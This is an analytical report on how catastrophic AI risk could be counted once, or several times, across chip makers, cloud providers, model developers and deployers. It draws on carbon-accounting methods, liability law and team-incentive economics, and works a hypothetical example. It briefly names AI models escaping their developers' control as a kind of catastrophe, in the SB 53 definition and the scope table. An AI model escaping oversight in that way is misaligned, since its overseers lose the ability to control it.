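# Double counting catastrophic AI risk across chip makers, cloud providers, developers and deployers

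## The AI supply chain and what it means to count a risk twice

Double counting a catastrophic AI risk means recording it in more than one company's account, or more than once in the same company's account. The problem arises because several companies contribute to a single AI product. One designs the chips, another runs them in data centres, a third trains a model there, and a fourth puts the model into a product. If somebody uses that product to attack a power grid, the attack has depended on all four companies. A regulator who asks each of them how much catastrophic risk it creates may hear about the same attack four times.

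Carbon accountants faced this problem long before AI companies did, because several companies also tend to contribute to the same tonne of carbon dioxide. There are three broad ways to assign jointly caused AI risk. A full charge counts the whole risk against every company. A split share assigns each company a fraction of the risk, and the fractions add up to one. A control-point charge assigns the risk to the company that the rule-maker judges best able to reduce it. The choice depends largely on who in the chain can reduce the risk and what people want the figures for.

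### The four layers

A layer is one stage of the AI supply chain. This report uses four: chip makers, cloud providers, developers and deployers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of company, including hosting services and firms that adapt existing models, but four layers are enough to show where double counting comes from.

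Chip makers supply the processors on which models train and run. NVIDIA and AMD design such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip maker knows its buyers, but it probably knows much less about what they compute. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that a company in a supply chain usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but may know nothing about those further along. The paper calls the limit of this knowledge the accountability horizon. For a chip maker that sells to a cloud provider, the developer is two steps away and the deployer is three.

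Cloud providers install the chips in data centres and rent out computing. Nearly all AI deployments depend on companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what in AI supply chains. A cloud provider holds its customers' names, orders and bills. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concluded that a provider could probably tell from data it already collects whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale, and could estimate how many calculations the job used. To check what the customer's code did or what data went into it, the provider would have to inspect them directly. Some providers already offered "confidential compute" services, whose design makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data, according to *Oversight for Frontier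 AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, train general-purpose models and offer them to others. A developer knows how it trained and tested its model. If it also serves the model over the internet, its customers' requests pass through systems it controls. The purpose of a request is harder to see, and Wang and colleagues argue that many eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard, if not impossible, to foresee. If a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model elsewhere, and the developer can't see those requests.

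Deployers put a model to use in a product, a service or their own operations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. A supply chain may contain several deployers, working in sequence or in parallel. A deployer knows its own customers and purposes, but it typically has no access to the model's internals and often has little information about how the developer trained and tested it.

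The knowledge needed to estimate a catastrophic risk is therefore split among companies. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess the risk reliably. This problem is more basic than double counting, and it affects every figure in every account, whichever charging rule applies.

Companies can also work in more than one layer. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing, trains models and builds them into its own products. OpenAI develops models and deploys them in a chatbot. Sheh and Geappen (2025) point out in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* that one company can hold several roles and several companies can share one. The same cloud provider may appear at several points in a single chain, for instance by hosting the model for its developer and, separately,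 the deployer's application.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. One recorded chain runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. The best-connected tenth of the companies held about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. For chips and computing, the ties among 740 companies were as concentrated as if about 18 companies had held equal shares of them. These numbers count publicly reported relationships, not sales, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so they are a rough guide to market power at best. They do suggest that a small group of companies would appear in many chains, and so in many risk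 accounts.

### Catastrophic risk, expected harm and risk budgets

Catastrophic risk here means the yearly probability that AI causes an event with very large loss of life or property. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of choice. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

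The law's definition covers the risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to such an incident. This wording matters for double counting because a material contributor need not be the only cause, and a chip maker, a cloud provider and a deployer could also have contributed materially to the same deaths.

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1% yearly chance of $1 billion in damage comes to an expected harm of $10 million a year.

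A risk budget is the total amount of catastrophic risk that a society, regulator or company has decided to tolerate over a period. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, use the term "risk tolerance" for the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems, and want regulators to set it through a democratic process. Their model is aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable figure.

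Inside one organisation, dividing up a budget is fairly simple on paper. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, writes an organisation's total budget as a sum of three parts,

$$B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)},$$

for datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system's total risk to stay at or below *B*. The organisation can see all three parts and decide where one ends and the next begins. Separate companies have no shared ledger of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to describe risk in a way that stays comparable between measurement methods and still registers risk accumulating across the whole ecosystem.

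### One power station in three accounts

Carbon accounting has settled terms for this situation. They come from GHG Protocol, whose standards tell companies how to account for their greenhouse gas emissions. Its *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from operations the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all its other indirect emissions, both from its supply chain and from the use of what it sells.

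Suppose a gas-fired power station emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide while generating electricity for a data centre, and the data centre rents all its computing to one AI developer. The 1,000 tonnes are scope 1 emissions for the power station, which burned the gas. They are scope 2 for the data centre, which bought the electricity, and scope 3 for the developer, which rented the computing. Each of the three accounts is correct, but adding them together gives 3,000 tonnes, three times the amount emitted.

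GHG Protocol treats counting an emission twice in one company's account as an error, but it accepts the same emission appearing in several companies' accounts. If the developer owned some servers, for example, it would be wrong to enter the emissions from making them under both "purchased goods" and "capital goods". The categories are designed not to overlap, and a company that finds a possible duplicate should report the emission once and say where. The overlap between the power station, the data centre and the developer, however, is deliberate. GHG Protocol calls such overlap a natural feature of a value chain, since the companies have different ways of cutting the same emission. In its own example, a manufacturer can make an appliance more efficient, a shop can stock better models and the owner can use the appliance less wastefully. There is some debate among carbon accountants about whether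 this reasoning holds up in practice.

Both kinds of repetition can occur with AI risk, and they are hard to tell apart because the layers of the supply chain blur together. Suppose a company's cloud division and model division each report the probability of the same catastrophe. The company's account then contains a duplicate, and an auditor should strike out one entry. If the cloud division were a separate firm, the same two entries would be an overlap between companies, which a full charge would allow. When Cen and colleagues cleaned their data, they found no standard answer to whether Google DeepMind counts as its own organisation, as part of Google, or as part of Google's parent, Alphabet. Any rule on double counting has to define where one company ends before anyone can apply it.

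### What people do with a risk figure

Whether an overlap does harm depends on how the figures are used. They might be added up, for instance to check whether an industry has stayed within a risk budget. The GHG Protocol warns against doing this with scope 3 figures, which should not be summed across companies to find a region's emissions.

Another use is setting incentives. A tax, fine or insurance premium that rises with a company's recorded risk gives the company a reason to lower that risk. The strength of the incentive depends on how much the company saves by taking a precaution, so the risks recorded for different companies need not add up to any particular total.

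Compensating victims is different again, because their losses are a fixed sum that somebody has to pay. Wang and colleagues explain that under American product liability law, every company in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the court leaves the companies to settle who ultimately pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, to manufacturers of defective components and software.

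The remaining use is disclosure, which tells the public or a regulator what a company knows about its own risk. Legislators have gone further on disclosure than on the other uses. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American think tank AEI, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Under the California law, a developer that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and has yearly revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model of that size. A chip maker or cloud provider that trains no such model does not have to publish anything under this law, however much other companies' models depend on its products.

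### A running example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. Each year, there is a 0.5 probability that somebody attempts to use an AI system for an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. Each of the four layers has a safeguard that might stop the attack. The chip maker vets its buyers, the cloud provider screens its customers, the developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the deployer watches for suspicious users. The attack succeeds only if all four safeguards fail.

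| Layer | Probability that its safeguard fails | Yearly cost of halving that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 0.5 | $40 million |
| Cloud provider | 0.2 | $10 million |
| Developer | 0.1 | $20 million |
| Deployer | 0.2 | $5 million |

The safeguards fail independently of one another, so the yearly risk is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the four probabilities of failure:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.001.$$

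That is one chance in a thousand each year. Multiplied by $100 billion, it gives an expected harm of $100 million a year.

Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is optimistic. Sheh and Geappen warn that the risks from different suppliers of an AI system may interact in ways that are hard to work out. If one company ran both the cloud and the model, a single stolen password might defeat both safeguards. If the cloud provider's safeguard failed every time the developer's did, the yearly risk would be 0.005, five times as high. The example assumes independence to keep the arithmetic simple, and because double counting arises even in this case.

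If the deployer's safeguard never failed, its 0.2 would become zero, and so would the whole product. The deployer can therefore truthfully say that the entire risk of 0.001 depends on its own safeguard. The chip maker, cloud provider and developer can each say the same, because a perfect safeguard at any one of them would also bring the product to zero. Adding the four claims together gives 0.004, although the risk is still 0.001.

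This happens because the total risk is a product, which can't be split into one term per company as a sum of four separate risks could be. The layers do differ on other measures. For example, the risk would rise to 0.01 if the developer had no safeguard, but only to 0.002 if the chip maker had none. Choosing one of these measures to set a company's share requires a judgment about fairness or incentives that can't be derived from the probabilities.

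There is, however, a definite answer to the question of which companies ought to take more care, if the aim is to keep the combined cost of harm and precautions as low as possible. Each layer can halve its own probability of failure at the cost in the table above, and each halving cuts whatever expected harm remains by half. In millions of dollars a year:

| Layers that halve their failure rate | Remaining expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
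|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deployer | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Deployer and cloud provider | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Deployer, cloud provider and developer | 12.5 | 35 | 47.5 |
| All four | 6.25 | 75 | 81.25 |

Society's total is lowest, at $40 million, when the deployer and the cloud provider act and the other two leave their safeguards as they are. The closest of the other eleven combinations, the deployer with the developer, comes to $50 million. Once the deployer and the cloud provider have acted, the developer would have to spend $20 million to remove $12.5 million of harm.

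The value of a precaution depends on what the other companies have done. The deployer's $5 million precaution removes $50 million of expected harm if nobody else acts and $6.25 million if everybody else already has, so it is worthwhile either way. The chip maker's $40 million precaution would also remove $50 million if it acted alone, but only $12.5 million once the deployer and the cloud provider have acted, which is less than it costs. The chip maker probably can't see whether the deployer has acted, because the deployer is three steps down the chain.

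## How carbon accounting assigns one emission to several companies

Carbon accountants disagree about how to assign a tonne of carbon dioxide that several companies helped to emit. Under the GHG Protocol, every company in the chain reports it. National inventories assign it to one country, usually the one where the fuel was burned. Newer proposals assign it to one company at a time and transfer it to the buyer with each sale. Each method has a rough equivalent for AI, but a risk can only be estimated, not measured afterwards as emissions can.

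### Overlap between companies

Under the GHG Protocol, a company controls its direct emissions and influences its indirect emissions through what it buys, designs and sells. Scope 3 has fifteen categories of indirect emissions. Eight cover emissions upstream of the company, and seven cover emissions downstream, including those from products it gives away.

The power station that supplies the data centre shows why influence leads to overlap. Suppose the data centre uses 2,500 megawatt-hours of electricity and the station emits 0.4 tonnes for each one:

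$$2{,}500 \times 0.4 = 1{,}000 \text{ tonnes}.$$

The data centre can lower the first number by using less electricity, and the station can lower the second by burning a cleaner fuel. Halving either number saves 500 tonnes. If only the station reported the emissions, the data centre could halve its consumption and see no change in its own account. For this reason, the World Resources Institute (WRI), in *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting*, calls double counting one of the standard's greatest strengths. WRI is one of the two organisations that convene GHG Protocol, so it has a stake in the dispute.

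A company may not count the same emission twice within one inventory, because it uses the total to track progress towards its target. If the developer's servers were entered twice, removing them would appear to cut emissions by twice the real amount.

Adding scope 3 figures across companies can inflate the total several times over. *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2025) cites an estimate that direct emissions make up, on average, 18% of the footprint a company can control, with its suppliers emitting the rest. If that share held for the whole economy, adding up these footprints would give about 5.6 tonnes for every tonne emitted (1 ÷ 0.18). This figure is rough because the average may not be weighted by company size, and it excludes emissions from the use of the companies' products, which can be much larger. For oil and gas companies, WRI puts emissions from sold products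 at about 90% of the total, and many of those tonnes are also scope 1 emissions for an airline, a factory or a power station.

Adding up scope 1 figures carries less risk of double counting, because each chimney or engine falls in only one company's scope 1 if all the companies define control in the same way. A regulator who wants a total can therefore add up scope 1 and ignore scopes 2 and 3, although the total would leave out households' own emissions.

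Once reductions are worth money, they need stricter treatment than emissions. Suppose the station halves its emissions per unit of electricity and the data centre halves its electricity use. Emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to 250, a saving of 750, but either measure alone would have saved 500. If each company sold credits for 500 tonnes, their credits would cover all 1,000 tonnes even though 250 were still emitted. Under the GHG Protocol, several companies may report the same reduction if they acknowledge the overlap, but they should settle by contract which one owns any credit.

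### Producers, consumers and fuel suppliers

Governments usually want national totals that add up to the world total, so each of their accounting methods assigns a tonne of emissions to only one country. Production-based accounting assigns it to the country where the gas enters the atmosphere, and consumption-based accounting to the country of the final buyer. If a Chinese factory makes a laptop for a British customer, the emissions from making it count towards China's total under the first method and Britain's under the second. Britain's legally binding targets use production-based figures, as *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* explains. The British government also publishes consumption-based figures.

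Supporters of production-based accounting argue that it is fair because the producing country earns the wages, profits and taxes from the factory. Supporters of consumption-based accounting reply that the factory made the goods for people in other countries, who are often richer and get to use them.

People also disagree about which method creates better incentives. Production-based accounting assigns emissions to the country where someone can cut them directly, because its government can regulate the factories and their owners choose the fuel and machinery. But a country can also improve its production account by closing a steelworks and importing the steel, which leaves world emissions unchanged, or raises them if the foreign steelworks is dirtier. A consumption account would still include that steel. However, the importing government has little power over a foreign steelworks and needs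 a model of world trade to estimate its emissions. The exporting country also gets less credit for cleaning up the steelworks, because the improvement appears in its customers' accounts. The case for consumption-based accounting therefore depends largely on whether buyers can change what foreign producers do, for instance by taxing imports or switching suppliers.

*Tracing two decades of carbon emissions using a network approach* followed the emissions traded among about a hundred countries for twenty years. Individual exchanges became less carbon-intensive, but trade grew enough that the total flowing from net exporters of emissions to net importers still rose. This suggests that the choice of accounting method has come to matter more. The increase doesn't show that countries moved factories abroad to meet climate targets, since growing trade could have caused it without any targets.

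Extraction-based accounting assigns emissions to the country that took the fuel out of the ground. Income-based accounting assigns them to whoever earned wages, profits or interest by supplying something that made the emissions possible. An oil exporter would carry a large share under either method, even if it burned little oil itself. Supporters consider this fair because the exporter profits from the damage. It could also give extractors a reason to leave fuel in the ground, although others may then sell more.

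*The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions* (Davis, Peters and Caldeira, 2011) compares the extraction, production and consumption of carbon with a single set of accounts. According to The Conversation's *Where do emissions come from*, the paper used 2004 trade data for 57 industries and 112 countries. Fuels that crossed a border before anyone burned them accounted for 10.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 37% of world emissions. Production-based accounting assigns these emissions to the country that burned the fuel, while extraction-based accounting assigns them to the country that extracted it. Another 6.4 billion tonnes, or 23%, came from making goods that people in other countries bought, and consumption-based accounting assigns these to the buyers' countries instead of the producers'. A single country's total may change much less between methods, because its imports and exports partly cancel.

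Countries can still double count emissions if they choose different methods. Suppose a factory in country A emits 100 tonnes making servers for country B. If both countries use production-based accounting, A records 100 tonnes and B records none. If A counts production and B counts consumption, both record the 100 tonnes. If A counts consumption and B counts production, neither country records them.

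Avoiding double counting can also assign emissions to the wrong country. *Global Combustion CO2 Accounting Neglects the Origin of Traded Fossil Fuels* describes a common method that counts only coal, crude oil and natural gas. It leaves out petrol and electricity, because counting both crude oil and the petrol made from it would record the same carbon twice. But if a country refines crude oil and exports the petrol, its account still includes the emissions from the cars that burn it abroad.

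### Ledgers that record each tonne once

Kaplan and Ramanna want companies to account for carbon much as they account for stock in a warehouse. Each company keeps a ledger of "E-liabilities", the emissions for which it is currently responsible. It measures its direct emissions, adds the emissions that came with everything it bought, and divides the total among its products according to which products caused them. When it sells a product, it removes that product's emissions from its ledger and the buyer adds them. An outside auditor checks the figures.

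Equipment that lasts several years goes through the ledger gradually. Suppose that making the data centre's chips emitted 200 tonnes and that the chips last four years, so the data centre assigns 50 tonnes to each year's computing. If the developer sells all its output to one deployer, and nobody emits anything else, one year's emissions move as follows:

| Event | Who holds the emissions afterwards | Tonnes |
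|---|---|---|
| The station burns the gas | Power station | 1,000 |
| The station sells the electricity | Data centre | 1,050, including 50 for the chips |
| The data centre rents out its computing | Developer | 1,050 |
| The developer sells access to its model | Deployer | 1,050 |
| The deployer sells its product to the public | The buyers' country | 1,050 |

The remaining 150 tonnes from the chips stay on the data centre's ledger for later years. The total is 1,200 tonnes at every stage after the data centre receives the electricity. Emissions can't disappear within a company. Each country keeps one ledger for all its consumers, so individuals don't need their own.

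A ledger leaves out what happens to a product after the sale. Kaplan and Ramanna argue that companies in a market economy generally can't dictate how customers use their products. WRI objects that this lets companies shift responsibility to their customers. A fertiliser maker, for example, would pass on the emissions from its factory and have no responsibility for emissions from the fields where the fertiliser is used. Kaplan and Ramanna later added some disclosure of the energy that consumer products use, but WRI points out that this excludes products sold to other businesses.

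The objection is strongest when the seller's design largely determines how much the buyer will emit. If a truck maker improves its engines, the ledger records the fuel savings in the haulier's account, and the truck maker gains only if hauliers will pay more for a cleaner truck. But the ledger has the advantage for comparing two batches of steel, because each batch carries one figure covering all emissions up to the point of sale.

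The ledger's other difficulty is that it depends on suppliers. WRI describes a pilot at a tyre company that included only four of the 200 raw materials in a tyre, and even those figures were estimates. It doubts a voluntary system could reach every supplier, since a large company may have up to 100,000. Kaplan and Ramanna reply that a handful of companies can start and that the figures will improve as others join. They founded the institute that promotes the method, so they have an institutional interest in the argument, as WRI does.

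### The two systems in late 2026

Neither the ledger nor the new scope 3 rules were final by late 2026. GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it would combine its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It plans to consult the public on a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the combined standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, the 2011 scope 3 standard applies.

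The proposals so far would keep the overlap between companies and in some places extend it. GHG Protocol's progress report *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) suggests making companies report at least 95% of their required scope 3 emissions. It also suggests adding a sixteenth category for "facilitated" emissions, which come from activities that a company earns money from but doesn't buy, sell or own. Most entries in this category would be optional.

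Another proposal would require investors to include the scope 3 emissions of the companies they finance. An investor could then count the same emissions more than once in its own account, because several of those companies report them. If a bank finances a tenth of the power station, a tenth of the data centre and a tenth of the developer, it could record 100 of the same 1,000 tonnes three times. To remove the duplicates, it would have to know that the three clients belong to the same supply chain.

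A coalition called Carbon Measures, whose backers include BlackRock, BASF and ExxonMobil, began promoting the ledger in October 2025, according to Verdantix's *Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting Will Upend The GHG Protocol After 2030* (2025). An oil company has an interest in a system that doesn't count emissions from the fuel its customers burn as its own. The coalition and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) set up a panel of 21 experts, co-chaired by Ramanna, to design the rules. ICC's *Mission, Opportunity, and Principles* (2026), published in July, requires each unit of emissions to belong to "one and only one entity" at any time. It is a two-page statement of aims, and the panel had yet to design the framework. In September, ICC and Carbon Measures named Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia, to chair a new group advising the panel.

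### Scopes for AI companies

There appears to be no published scheme of scopes for catastrophic AI risk, so the mapping here is only an illustration. It sorts catastrophes by who operated the AI system that caused the harm. Scope 1 covers systems the company operates itself. Scope 2 covers systems a supplier operates to provide the company with computing or model access, the closest equivalents in AI to electricity. Scope 3 covers all other systems in the company's chain.

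| Layer | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | An AI agent that designs its chips escapes its control | A model it rents for design work escapes at the developer | Somebody misuses a system that runs on its chips |
| Cloud provider | An AI agent that manages its data centres causes a disaster | A model it rents for its own staff escapes at the developer | A customer trains or runs a dangerous model on its machines |
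| Developer | Its model escapes during testing, or somebody misuses its own chatbot | An AI agent that manages its rented data centre causes a disaster | Somebody misuses a deployer's product or a downloaded copy of the model |
| Deployer | Somebody misuses its product | The model it rents escapes at the developer | A business customer builds on its product, and somebody misuses the result |

In the running example, the attacker uses the deployer's product, so the risk of 0.001 counts as scope 1 for the deployer and scope 3 for the chip maker, the cloud provider and the developer. Adding all four entries gives 0.004, as before, but adding only scope 1 entries gives the correct total of 0.001. A regulator could use the scope 1 figures for an industry total and still ask the other companies what they are doing about the same risk.

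This works only if everybody agrees on who operates a system. A power station's carbon dioxide comes out of its chimney, so the source is easy to identify. When somebody misuses an AI product, the deployer runs the application, the developer may run the model behind it, and the cloud provider's machines do the calculations. All three could plausibly claim that one of the others was the operator. If each claim succeeded, no company would count the risk in its scope 1.

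Shareholdings complicate the accounting further, since Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it. Under one of GHG Protocol's current options, a company counts its share of a part-owned business's emissions in scope 1. Under another, it counts only emissions from operations it controls in scope 1 and puts the rest in scope 3. The revision would remove the ownership-share option. An AI standard would also need to choose between these methods before anyone could add up scope 1 across companies.

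The chip maker is most like a fuel extractor, because it is one of a few companies selling a physical input that every later company needs. The deployer is the emitter in the running example, because it operates the product through which the attack happens. If a model escaped during testing, the developer would be the emitter instead. The cloud provider is in the middle of the supply chain. *Mitigating CO2 emissions associated with digital economy sectors through whole supply chain* uses a "betweenness-based" measure alongside the income, production and consumption methods. This measure counts the emissions that pass through an industry on their way between others, and it may describe a cloud provider better than the other three methods do.

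The final buyer is harder to identify. The deployer's customers buy the product, and in the running example one of them is the attacker. Consumption-based accounting would assign the risk to the attacker, who would not keep an account. Kaplan and Ramanna's solution for consumers would move it to the attacker's country. That might help a government decide how much risk to tolerate, but it would give the four companies no reason to improve their safeguards. If the accounts stopped at the last company instead, the deployer would be both the emitter and the final buyer, and the dispute between production-based and consumption-based accounting would largely disappear.

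Two jurisdictions could also choose different methods, as countries A and B did. If the developer's home state counts risk at the developer and the deployer's home state counts it at the deployer, both states' totals include the same 0.001. Neither total includes it if the developer's state counts only deployers and the deployer's state counts only developers. California's law already focuses on developers, so whether the risk is counted twice or left out will depend on the method other governments choose.

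GHG Protocol's standard lets a company leave out the downstream emissions of an intermediate product, one that other companies process or build into something else, if it discloses and justifies the omission. Chips and general-purpose models are both intermediate products with many possible uses. If the same exception applied to AI risk, a chip maker might leave out nearly all of the catastrophic risk connected to its business. The proposed category for facilitated emissions would instead widen what companies can report, since it has an entry for licensing. A developer that licenses its model to others could report what they do with it, but wouldn't have to, because most of that category is optional.

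### Tonnes and probabilities

Most emissions figures describe past emissions, whereas a risk account consists entirely of projections. The EFI Foundation (2025) deliberately limits the carbon ledger it designed to verifiable results, excluding projections of what will happen to the carbon later. Scope 3 does include some forecasts. For example, a company that sells a boiler reports in the year of the sale the emissions expected over the boiler's life. But those forecasts are easier to correct than risk projections, because people can later check how much gas the boilers burned.

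There is usually no such check on a rare catastrophe. If the yearly risk is 0.001, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 99%. If the risk is 0.01, the chance is still about 90%, so ten years without an attack would hardly help an auditor tell the two apart. GHG Protocol's draft would require companies to separate their scope 3 figures by the kind of data behind them, with an "unclassified" group for the rest. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, because a failure rate measured in a thousand test attacks deserves more trust than a guess about how many people will attempt a real one.

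Adding up separate risks is less of a problem. If two unrelated supply chains each carry a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.001999, almost exactly the sum. Expected harms add exactly, as long as the damage from one catastrophe doesn't change the damage from the other. Two chains with an expected harm of $100 million each have a combined expected harm of $200 million, even if the same event could set off both catastrophes.

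A jointly caused risk is hard to divide among the layers. Carbon accounting has some of this difficulty too, as in the electricity example, which also multiplied two companies' numbers. But each stage in a carbon chain usually adds emissions of its own. The chip factory emits 200 tonnes even if nobody ever uses the chips. In the running example, no layer has a separate risk to report, because the attack can succeed only if all four safeguards fail. The safeguards also reduce the risk along the chain, whereas emissions normally add up.

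One could try to record how much risk each layer removes. The four safeguards bring the 0.5 probability of an attempt down to 0.001, so they remove 0.499 between them. The share credited to each layer depends on where the accountant starts:

| Layer | Risk removed, starting from the chip maker | Risk removed, starting from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Cloud provider | 0.200 | 0.008 |
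| Developer | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Deployer | 0.004 | 0.400 |

Both columns add up to 0.499, but the chip maker's safeguard looks 250 times as valuable in the first as in the second, even though the safeguards are the same in both. A carbon ledger avoids this because the station emits 1,000 tonnes whether the auditor visits it or the data centre first.

Kaplan and Ramanna's rules would also prevent companies from recording safeguards as assets. A company can record and sell an asset only for carbon dioxide that somebody has removed from the atmosphere for the long term. Avoiding an emission leaves the company with a smaller liability, not an asset. All four safeguards in the example work by avoidance, so no company could sell its safeguards to another as offsets.

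The ledger does let companies pass information down the chain. The chip maker could tell the cloud provider that its safeguard fails half the time. The cloud provider would multiply that 0.5 by its own failure rate of 0.2 and pass on 0.1. After multiplying by their own failure rates, the developer would pass on 0.01 and the deployer would arrive at 0.002. Multiplying this by the 0.5 probability of an attempt gives the correct risk of 0.001. The deployer could calculate the total risk using information from only its direct supplier, without seeing any of the chip maker's business.

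The information would flow in only one direction, so the chip maker still wouldn't know whether the deployer had taken precautions. The method also underestimates the risk if safeguards tend to fail together. In the earlier case where the cloud provider's safeguard always failed along with the developer's, the deployer would still calculate 0.001 instead of the true 0.005. An auditor who checked each company's figure separately could approve all of them, so somebody would have to examine the cloud provider and the developer together to find the mistake.

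## The case for charging every company with the whole risk

The main argument for a full charge is that a company that pays for only part of a harm will skip some precautions that would benefit society more than they cost. If several companies can each reduce the same harm, a regulator who wants the right precautions from all of them has to charge each one for the whole harm, so the charges add up to several times the damage. Economists worked this out for teams of workers and later applied it to polluted rivers and to carbon.

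### Why a share gives too little incentive

Dillbary's *Tortfest* (2013) describes four bystanders who can each save a stranger from an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. If the law makes them split the damage equally, each expects to pay $25, and none will spend $60 to avoid that. The stranger suffers a harm that any of the four could have prevented for less than the harm itself costs. Lawyers call this the dilution of liability. With fifty bystanders, nobody would spend more than $2.

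Any share below one has a similar effect. Suppose a company carries a fraction *s* of a joint harm, and a precaution would cost *c* and reduce the harm by *b*. Society gains from the precaution if *c* is less than *b*, but the company gains only if *c* is less than *s* × *b*. It will skip every precaution whose cost falls between *s* × *b* and *b*, and the two are equal only when *s* is one. This applies to each company separately, so four companies must each carry a share of one, for a total of four.

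Suppose each layer in the running example carried a quarter of the risk. Once the deployer had acted, the cloud provider could spend $10 million to remove another $25 million of expected harm. But its bill would fall by only $6.25 million, so it would not spend the money.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the general problem for a team whose members divide what they produce. Everybody can see the team's output, *x*, but nobody can see how hard each member works. If member *i* puts in effort *a<sub>i</sub>* at a personal cost of *v<sub>i</sub>*, the best effort for the team as a whole is the point where a little more effort would cost the member exactly what it adds to output:

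$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

A member whose pay is *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) looks only at the effect on that pay, and stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations can hold only if *s<sub>i</sub>*′ equals one, which means each member receives an extra dollar for every extra dollar of output. But if the members' pay always adds up to the output, an extra dollar of output raises their combined pay by only one dollar, so a team of two or more can't meet both conditions.

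This short derivation covers only pay rules that change smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a longer proof that covers the rest. When output falls slightly, nobody can tell who slacked, so everybody's pay has to fall by enough to deter the person responsible. In a team of *n* people, the combined pay cut must therefore be about *n* times the lost output, but a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produced can cut combined pay only by the lost output.

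One solution is to let the payments add up to more or less than the total. For example, the team could pay each member a bonus that slightly more than compensates for their effort if output reaches the best level, and nothing if it falls short. Someone outside the team must then keep whatever the members don't receive. Holmström concluded that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the team an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the partners. When several parties cause a harm together, the state can act as the outsider by collecting more in total than the damage.

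Carbon footprints raise the same problem. In *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting*, Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2013) model a supply chain whose emissions come from separate processes, each influenced by any combination of firms. In one version, a government allocates the emissions to firms and taxes each firm on its allocation. In the other, one firm volunteers to offset all the chain's emissions and recovers some of the cost through contracts with the rest. In both versions, the firms put in the best level of effort only if their allocations add up to more than the total emissions, even when the tax on each tonne equals the damage it does. An earlier draft, *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* (2011), calls the usual focus on avoiding double counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives.

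Suppose, for example, that the power station and the data centre face a tax of $100 a tonne, and the data centre can spend $7,000 on cooling equipment that cuts its electricity use by a tenth. The equipment would prevent 100 of the 1,000 tonnes of emissions, worth $10,000. If each company is taxed on half the emissions, the equipment lowers the data centre's tax by $5,000, so the data centre doesn't buy it. If each is taxed on all 1,000 tonnes, the equipment lowers the data centre's tax by $10,000, so it does. The same reasoning applies to the power station's choice of fuel.

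The government could also get this result by keeping the half shares and doubling the tax to $200, because the incentive depends on the share multiplied by the rate. But the higher rate would also apply to emissions that only one firm can influence, such as those from its own delivery vans. That firm would then spend up to $200 to prevent $100 of damage.

### Taxes on total pollution

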